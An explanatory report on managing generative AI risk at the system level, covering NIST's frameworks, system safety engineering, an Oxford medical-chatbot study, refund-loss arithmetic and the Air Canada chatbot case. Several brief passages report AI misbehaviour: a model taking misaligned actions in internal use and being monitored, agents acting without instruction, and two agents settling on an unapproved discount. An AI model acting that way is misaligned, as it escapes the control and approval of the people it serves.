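# Managing the Risks of Generative AI Beyond Testing the Model

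## Generative AI systems, model testing and the general risk frameworks

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, computer code or other content in response to an input, usually a written request. An organisation manages the risks of generative AI by identifying what harm its use of the software could cause, reducing that harm, and detecting and responding to any harm that still occurs. This work includes testing the underlying model, but it also covers people, suppliers, procedures and the setting in which the software runs.

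Much of the general guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements and standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), usually called the AI RMF, sets out a method for managing the risks of any kind of AI. A companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, applies that method to generative AI.

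### Model, system, deployment and organisation

A furniture shop might put a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about returns. The assistant is built on a generative AI model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The shop buys access to the model from a developer, an organisation that trains or adapts models, and thousands of other businesses may use the same one.

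The shop's generative AI system includes the model, the written instructions that keep the model's answers polite and about furniture, the returns policy that the software looks up before each answer, a connection to the order database, a filter for abusive language, and the chat window. If someone at the shop uploads an out-of-date returns policy, the system starts giving wrong answers even though the model has not changed.

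A deployment is the system in use for a particular purpose, with particular people, in a particular setting. Here, those people are customers asking about refunds, some angry and some writing in a second language, and two employees who take over conversations the assistant cannot finish. If the shop later lets its purchasing staff use the same system to draft letters to suppliers, that is a separate deployment, with different users and different ways to go wrong.

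All of this sits within an organisation, in this case the shop. As the deployer, the shop decides whether to offer the assistant, who is accountable for it, and when to switch it off.

Suppose the shop now lets the assistant issue refunds without asking anyone. It has become an agent, a system that can take actions through tools. US agencies draw the line between model and system in much the same place. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint guide by NIST and two security agencies, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, on which more below.)

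### What model tests measure

Model-level testing measures a model's behaviour apart from any particular deployment. Its two main forms are benchmarks and red-teaming, and developers commonly use both before releasing a model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tester runs the model on every task and reports a score, often the share of tasks completed correctly. Winogender Schemas, which NIST lists among its examples of bias benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. If a model correctly identifies whom "he" refers to but fails on the matching sentence with "she", the tester has found a gender bias. Because the tasks stay the same, a buyer can use a benchmark to compare two models, or a model with its predecessor.

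Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a model or system fail. Testers may try to extract instructions for a weapon, provoke an insult or get hold of someone's private data. According to NIST, a red team can consist of ordinary users, specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity, or both, and the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. The result is a list of failures, sometimes with a success rate for each kind of attack. The list proves that those failures are possible, but an empty list may only mean that nobody tried the right attack.

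Testers can also apply both methods to a whole system, and NIST encourages this. But a developer who sells one model to thousands of businesses cannot test it inside each of their systems, so the results a deployer receives are mostly about the model.

### Risk and trustworthiness in the AI RMF

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but its framework contains no formula for combining them. The simplest method is multiplication. If the returns assistant quotes the wrong deadline in one conversation out of 200, and each mistake costs the customer £40, the expected loss is 20 pence a conversation. Suppose the assistant also shows a customer somebody else's home address in one conversation out of 100,000. That error is 500 times rarer, but if the address belongs to a person hiding from a violent former partner, there is no sensible price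 for the consequence, and few people would rank it below the wrong deadline. Testing the model may help estimate the probabilities, but the consequences depend on the deployment.

The person in that example did not use the assistant on the day of the harm. NIST notes more generally that a system can harm people who do not use it. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society at large and the environment.

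NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear to achieve its objectives, within any limits imposed by law or its industry. But NIST warns against a tolerance of zero, because some incidents will happen regardless, and organisations that try to prevent all of them tend to put scarce resources in the wrong places.

The aim of the whole exercise is trustworthiness, which NIST breaks into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is

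- valid and reliable: it does the job intended for it, and goes on doing it;
- safe;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures;
- accountable and transparent: people can find out what it does and who answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it arrived at an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias under control.

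NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. The characteristics can also conflict. If the shop keeps every transcript for a year, it can trace a complaint more easily, but it also holds a year of its customers' private details.

Four functions organise the work. Govern covers the whole organisation, including its policies, division of responsibilities, inventory of AI systems and procedures for retiring them. Map establishes the context of a given system: what it is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what good or harm could follow. Under Measure, the organisation tests and tracks the risks identified under Map, and this includes most benchmarking and red-teaming. Under Manage, it decides whether to reduce each risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it by abandoning that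 use, or accept it. Manage also includes monitoring a system after release, responding to incidents and switching the system off.

The Govern function applies at every stage of a system's life, while an organisation can carry out the other functions for one system at a time. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that describes the functions, warns that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order.

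In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts before publishing version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Because of that breadth, it contains few thresholds, and two organisations can both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

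### The Generative AI Profile

A NIST profile applies the framework's functions to a particular setting, application or technology. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 instructed NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST released a first draft of this profile on 29 April 2024 and the final version, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July.

The first half of the text describes twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse. In NIST's order, they are:

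1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content in a confident tone, popularly "hallucination".
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm or crime.
4. Data privacy: leaks, misuse or exposure of personal data.
5. Environmental impacts of the computing power that training and operation consume.
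6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. Human-AI configuration: people who trust a system too much or too little, or who become emotionally entangled with it.
8. Information integrity: cheap production of misleading content, up to large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and new openings for attacks on the AI system itself.
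10. Intellectual property: copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults who did not consent.
12. Value chain and component integration: third-party data, models or software of uncertain origin or quality.

NIST's list includes both properties of models and problems that arise when people interact with them. A tester can find confabulation by questioning a model on its own, but over-reliance occurs only when people use the system. NIST notes that many of the risks originate in human behaviour. It limited the list to risks for which there was evidence in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

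The second half consists of suggested actions. To gather them, NIST consulted a public working group that covered only four concerns: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Content provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and who has altered it, which watermarks, digital signatures or attached data can preserve. Incident disclosure means that an organisation tells others when its system has failed or done harm. NIST acknowledges that the actions mainly address these four concerns, and the result is uneven in places. For example, one heading under Measure is about evaluations with human subjects, yet two of its four actions deal with content provenance. That emphasis is useful for a news agency or a maker of image generators, but much of it is irrelevant to the furniture shop.

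Each action has a number that ties it to the AI RMF. The framework divides every function into categories and subcategories, and the Profile has a table for each subcategory it covers. For example, MG-4.3-002 is the second action under subcategory 4.3 of Manage and covers procedures for recording errors, near-misses and negative impacts. The table also lists the risks each action addresses, in this case confabulation and information integrity. A line at the foot of each table lists the kinds of work the subcategory involves, such as deployment or monitoring, so that readers can find the actions relevant to them. NIST does not expect everyone to take every action, because one that suits a developer may be irrelevant to a deployer.

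Published counts of the actions differ. The tables in the final text contain 212. (One number is misprinted, as "GV4.3--001", and a text search for the normal pattern will skip it.)

| Function | Prefix | Subcategories with actions | Suggested actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | GV | 15 | 58 |
| Map | MP | 9 | 39 |
| Measure | MS | 16 | 72 |
| Manage | MG | 9 | 43 |
| Total | | 49 | 212 |

About a third of the Profile's actions fall under Measure, the function that includes most testing. The count is a poor guide to importance, since some actions are a single short instruction and others combine a dozen tasks. Still, an organisation that only tests its model, however thoroughly, has not addressed most of the Profile.

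The Profile is most outdated on agents. Its action tables mention autonomous agents once, in a list of security threats. By October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA were devoting a guide to agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take.

### International standards and the EU AI Act

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published two voluntary standards that cover similar topics.

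ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews that an organisation uses to run its AI work in a repeating cycle. An outside auditor can check an organisation against these requirements and certify it. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, but it does not show that any model or product is safe.

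ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. It is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it. NIST also borrowed from ISO 31000, so an organisation that already uses the ISO vocabulary will find much of the AI RMF familiar. A voluntary standard can still become a contractual obligation, for instance when a large customer requires its suppliers to have ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

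The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is law, and violators can be fined. It also applies to companies outside Europe if they place AI systems on the EU market or if people in the EU use the output. Its requirements depend mainly on how a system is used. The Act prohibits a few practices, sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

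These duties apply in stages. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The original text set 2 August 2026 for most of the rest, including high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in those products. The 2024 text may no longer give the right dates, so the current consolidated regulation is the better source for anyone planning a high-risk use.

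### Where the NIST texts stand

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. By then NIST had done what the order required, and the Profile, which was always voluntary, has stayed on the agency's website.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for privacy professionals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition.

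The new name is easy to misread, because AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while federal documents now apply it to ordinary software. In most federal guidance of this period, "SI" can be read as "AI". For example, the OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has a framework for examining banks' use of "SI" in payments, fraud detection and customer service. Agencies also use the name inconsistently. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some were still writing "AI". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that has taken the new name, still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

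NIST is revising the substance as well. The American National Standards Institute notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests; the comment period ran until 6 October. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, as the successor to AI RMF 1.0. NIST's numbering rules reserve a change in the first digit for major revisions. The four functions seem likely to remain, since their names still appear in the illustration on the announcement. Until NIST issues a final version 2.0, the 2023 framework and the 2024 Profile remain the finished texts.

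## Why a well-tested model can still make an unsafe system

A business can build a harmful system on a model even if the developer tested the model thoroughly and reported the results honestly. Tests miss things, and even a perfect test of the model would not show what a user wants an answer for, which tools and records the system can reach, what people do with its output, or what somebody changes after the test. Engineers faced the same problem with missiles, aircraft and chemical plants long before generative AI, and they have a precise way of describing it.

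### Reliability and safety

System safety is an engineering approach that tries to prevent accidents by studying a whole system, including the people who run it. In an MIT Press interview on MIT News, Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor and a leading figure in the field, said that aerospace engineers created the approach in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the United States was building.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) distinguishes reliability from safety, two words that people often use interchangeably. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes were still reliable, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. A chemical plant can make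 its product reliably every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

Leveson's longer example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The ship was not on its normal route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not reach high enough, so crews there filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The car deck had no dividers, so the water ran to one side as the ship turned. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident.

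Somebody plainly failed that day, but a sleeping crewman does not adequately explain 193 deaths. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the cargo had each made reasonable decisions given the information they had, without knowing how those decisions would combine. Leveson concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property", and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It is not necessary because people sometimes prevent an accident by departing from procedure, which makes them unreliable but safe.

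A benchmark score measures reliability in this sense, because it records how often a model met the requirements that the benchmark's designers wrote down. Leveson also observes that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model tests it against the requirements the developer thought to include. The furniture shop has its own requirement that nobody gets a refund for a sofa they never bought, and no score from the developer directly measures whether that requirement is met.

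*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies system safety to AI (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy), argues that a generative AI system is no simpler than a ferry, even if one large model performs most of its functions. Treating that model as one component hides the many parts, inputs and human choices inside it, and accidents can still happen when no component has failed.

### What a test of the model leaves out

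Some of the missing information is context the model never receives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the example of a phishing email in *AI safety is not a model property*. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a project deadline, with a request to open an attachment. The attachment is the malicious part, and the model that drafts the email never processes it. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all. The furniture shop has the same problem when someone asks for the delivery address on an order. The request looks the same whether it comes from the customer or from a violent former partner who knows the customer's password.

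The consequences of an error also depend on what the developer or deployer has connected to the model. Suppose the returns assistant wrongly concludes that the shop owes a customer $200. If the assistant can only draft a message for an employee to approve, the employee may notice the error before any money moves. If it can issue refunds itself, it sends the money without that review. A benchmark would score the model the same way in both cases because the model made the same mistake.

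A model may also be connected to another model. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that models which behave well separately can, through imitation and feedback, jointly produce outcomes that no developer trained them to avoid. For example, a customer's shopping agent might haggle persistently with a shop's AI assistant that has been instructed to be accommodating. The two could settle on a discount that nobody at the shop would have approved, even though each had passed its own tests.

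A system can also change after it has been tested. Traditional safety approval assumes that the approved configuration will stay fixed until the next design change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a business that depends on another company's model cannot count on this, because the supplier may make updates that the business cannot control. Users also change their behavior as they discover what the system lets them do. These changes are partly why NIST's report AI 800-4 (2026) calls monitoring after deployment necessary.

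NIST warns in Appendix A.1.4 of its Generative AI Profile that current pre-release tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting in which people will use the system. One problem is that testers use tests designed for other purposes. Passing a licensing exam for human professionals does not show that a model is valid or reliable in that profession. Attempts to jailbreak a model, meaning to trick it into breaking its own rules, also do not systematically measure whether its everyday answers are right.

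NIST is also concerned that laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions, because testers often work with fixed datasets and simulations. The gap is probably wider for generative AI, because a small change in the wording of a request can change the output and people put the same system to very different uses. NIST adds that effects that build up slowly or spread across a whole society are hard to estimate.

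The appendix does not measure any of these gaps, and NIST still recommends testing before release until better methods mature. The best measurement comes from an experiment on the one factor not yet discussed, the people who use the output.

### The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. LLMs (large language models) are generative AI models that work with text. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

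The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each participant did at most two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

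The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no person in between. The table shows those results and how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right course of action | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
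| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people with chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

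Correct answers were lost at two points. The first was the conversation, where participants often left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely. In 16, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors handle this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), which also discusses the Oxford results, cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one.

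The second loss came when participants had to choose from the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%. Wording also affected the advice. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

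Cheaper tests would not have revealed the problem. The team scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The team then replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients did better than real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Across scenarios, their scores for naming conditions did not correlate with real people's scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action correlated only weakly.

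The experiment has limits, some of which favor the models. When tested alone, a model worked from a complete written case, which is easier than questioning a layperson. The scoring gave full credit for one correct condition and didn't penalize wrong ones, which favors longer lists. The participants were not ill or frightened. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages can't be applied to a chatbot released in late 2026. The gap may not be permanent, since developers can train a model to ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether real users will benefit.

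More recent evidence suggests that context still matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which the system recommended a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department for more than half of true emergencies. In borderline cases, the advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

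The most useful result for a deployer is that scores on the written cases did not reliably predict how well the models did in conversation. A hospital choosing a chatbot by how well it named conditions in the written cases would have ranked Llama 3 first and Command R+ last. In conversation, Command R+ came out ahead, although the margins of error overlap. The hospital could have learned this only by testing the chatbots with real people.

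### A refund assistant in numbers

A hypothetical example can show how much of a loss depends on things other than the model. Suppose a retailer has an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month and can issue refunds. Something goes wrong in 2% of conversations, or 2,000. A tenth of those, or 200, end in a wrong refund, which averages $200. The retailer loses 200 × $200 = $40,000 a month.

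It could reduce that sum in several ways. It could buy a model that makes half as many errors. It could have staff check refunds before they are paid, who might catch 80% of the wrong ones. Or it could limit how much the assistant can refund without a person's approval, so that the average wrong refund falls to $50.

| Change | Wrong refunds a month | Average size | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
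| None | 200 | $200 | $40,000 |
| Model makes half as many errors | 100 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Staff catch 80% of wrong refunds | 40 | $200 | $8,000 |
| Limit on refunds | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| All of these together | 20 | $50 | $1,000 |

A new model would have to cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4% to match the staff, or to 0.5% to match the limit. The retailer cannot retrain a model it rents, but it can probably set a limit within a day.

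The better model has one advantage that the table doesn't show. Of the 2,000 conversations that go wrong, 1,800 involve no wrong refund. In these, customers may get a false deadline, a rude reply or a refusal of money they are owed, and neither the refund check nor the limit helps them. Halving the model's error rate spares 900 of these customers. The table also leaves out the staff's wages and the annoyance of customers who are owed more than the limit and have to wait for a person.

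Multiplying the effects together, as the last row does, assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. If the better model eliminates the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, staff might catch only half of what remains, and the combined loss would be $2,500 instead of $1,000. Real reviewers may not catch anything close to 80% of errors, and the rate could also fall over time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that even modest model error rates can make an institution fragile if AI weakens its ability to notice and correct mistakes. If the retailer lets go of the employees who know the returns policy best, for example, the remaining staff might catch only 40% of wrong refunds. With staff checks as the only safeguard, the loss would then rise from $8,000 to $24,000, even though the model is as good as before.

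If someone posts a trick on a forum and wrong refunds rise from 0.2% to 1% of conversations, the monthly loss rises to $200,000 without any safeguard. With the limit, it is $50,000. That is still painful, but the limit works even though nobody foresaw the trick. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same point about ships, noting that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of a sinking.

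They also caution against adding more safeguards, which add complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues rank backup and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe, well below removing the hazard. On that view, the retailer should prefer the limit to the staff check, even though the check comes out $2,000 ahead in the table.

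### Whether safety is a property of the model

The retailer's case fits easily with the view that safety depends mostly on the system, but people disagree about how far that view extends. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a strong version, arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful question about AI safety without first specifying a context. They are mainly concerned with misuse, as in their phishing example. Someone with bad intentions can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests without revealing the rest of the plan.

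Disinformation works in the same way. Even a model that refused every request for a falsehood would summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased reluctance to vaccinate 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly at the point where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of malicious links, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

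They would have developers keep testing models but change the purpose of red-teaming. Someone can always misuse a model, so instead of testing whether misuse is possible, testers should find out what new things attackers can do with the model, early enough for others to prepare. They would also put outsiders in charge of this work, because a developer who builds the strongest possible attack may discover a danger it cannot fix and then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

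Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied about two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe agreed with many of their points but objected to the blanket statement. Some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the system or deployment level, and deciding which is which takes skill and careful thought.

Put this way, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce output that is harmful however it is used, such as synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also listed intimate images of adults who have not consented, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They added that refusing to generate any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails.

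A model that lacks context can still be safe in some respect if its developer is willing to block a whole category of output, including innocent uses. How often this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the category can do and how much people would miss it. Blocking office emails would be absurd because people would lose so many innocent uses. Three other cases are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

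**Dangerous capabilities.** On biological weapons, they argued that the information was already on the internet and that the difficult steps were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent. They also argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. Evidence at the time supported the claim about information. NIST reported in the Generative AI Profile that models offered minimal assistance beyond a search engine, but that finding applies to the models of 2024. If a later model can coach a novice through the laboratory work, the difficult steps become easier, and one deployer's filter cannot stop someone from using a different deployment. Lacking that ability is about as close as one can get to a safety property of the model, because a model without it cannot help an attacker in any context.

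Removing the ability may fail, and it makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who use the same biology. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes controls on the training data, changes to the model's internal workings, and safeguards around the finished system. Each has its own weaknesses when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. O'Keefe's view fits this case better, although a developer who acted on it would still need safeguards around the system.

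**Openly released weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer who publishes them can no longer filter requests, watch for abuse or suspend accounts. Whoever downloads the weights can leave out every safeguard around the model and can also retrain it, which may remove even its refusals. Because the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation, its main opportunity to reduce the danger is before release, when it can test for dangerous abilities, try to remove them, or decide not to publish.

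Narayanan and Kapoor advise assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. They and their colleagues found that the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The method is sound and does not depend on any particular model. But the software finding is from early 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the assessment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

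**Harm during development.** A model can also do damage before any customer has it, while its developer is training it or using it internally. In 2026, OpenAI described how one of its models had taken misaligned actions in internal use, where there was no outside deployer to catch the problem. The company trained the model further and also put safeguards around it, with a monitor that can pause a session and better ways for users to inspect what the model is doing.

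Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give the retailer the better advice, which is to assume that the model will make mistakes and that people will abuse it, and to put most of the effort into the system. O'Keefe is the better guide for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a very capable model. These decisions belong to different organisations, and neither can do the other's work.

The Oxford experiment also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that studying models makes sense for understanding the harms of relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice. Studying models does help, but Bean and colleagues found that people did badly even with models that could usually produce the right answer.

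### Upstream and downstream safety

If developers and deployers each hold part of the evidence, someone has to combine it. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, University of York safety researchers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) consider how to do this. They call the developer's work on a general model's capabilities and safeguards "upstream" safety, and the traditional engineering analysis of a product in its setting "downstream" safety.

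The setting affects which safeguards a system needs. For example, a humanoid robot needs different safety analyses for a care home and a factory. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

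Engineers have tried to analyse parts independently of their use, and McDermid and colleagues report that it is hard. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or motors at the rear only. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has vastly more possible uses than a motor, and developers who try to establish its safety in general have to cover them all.

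The two fields also work to very different standards. A downstream target might be at most one unsafe failure per million operations or hours of use, while developers report tests in which tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. McDermid and colleagues call this a very long way from acceptable, but then question that judgment because what is acceptable depends on the use. A success rate that is a nuisance when jailbreaks make the furniture shop's assistant swear would be alarming in a system that plans ships' voyages.

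To connect the two, they propose that developers turn their test results into "deviation classes", general ways a model can depart from what its users intend. A deployer's safety analyst would then ask what each kind of departure could do in a specific system. For example, a model may perform worse when conditions differ from those in its training data. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, the analyst would check whether the road signs differ, whether signs that look alike mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, because size affects how far away the car can detect them. For a returns assistant, the equivalent would be to take the developer's finding that the model sometimes invents facts and ask which invented facts would trigger a refund.

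Downstream engineers also look for common-mode failures, in which several safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. A popular design uses one model to check another, but if both were trained on the same data, they are likely to share weaknesses. If the retailer uses the same model to issue refunds and to review them, the reviewer may accept the mistakes it was supposed to catch, and the 80% in the table above would be far too high. A reviewing model trained on different data would be safer, though a buyer may find it hard to learn what data either developer used.

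Some upstream dangers extend beyond any single deployment. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights to an aircraft engine that breaks apart and sends fragments through power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers call this a "particular risk" and study it separately because its effects can spread so widely. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators should concentrate on risks of this kind and on direct uses of general models. Maritime, medical and other sector regulators would handle systems in their own fields and pass along anything with wider implications.

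Finally, they sketch a joint safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It would consist of modules, with the developer's tests and safeguards supporting the claims about the general-purpose model and a separate module covering the wider system, including human oversight. A deployer could then reuse the developer's evidence without mistaking it for the whole argument. In their view, work on the model's safety would contribute to the safety of the wider system while remaining an effort in its own right.

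So far this is a research programme. McDermid and colleagues call the deviation classes speculative, and they admit that safety engineers still do most such analysis by hand, which is impossible at the scale and speed of generative AI. Until developers publish their findings in such a form, a deployer has to work out for itself what each known weakness of the model could lead to in its own system.

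## Governance: inventory, ownership, risk tolerance and approval

Someone has to be responsible for working out what harm a model's weaknesses could cause in a particular system. A large organisation can easily fail to assign this work. For example, the engineers may assume that the lawyers have reviewed a new assistant, while the lawyers assume that the supplier has, and customer service may not hear about it until launch day. Governance settles who keeps track of the systems, who is accountable for each one, how much risk is acceptable, and who can refuse a release or stop a running system.

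Organizations can use the Govern actions in NIST's Generative AI Profile as a specification for this work. The retailer from the refund example illustrates how the actions fit together. It now wants its assistant, which handles 100,000 conversations a month, to issue refunds without human approval. All the retailer's figures are again hypothetical.

### Who answers for a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to a chatbot on the site, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel.

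In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

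The decision carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been generative AI. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot produced its words. The same reasoning would presumably cover an assistant built on a rented model, since the customer deals with the retailer and may never have heard of the model's developer.

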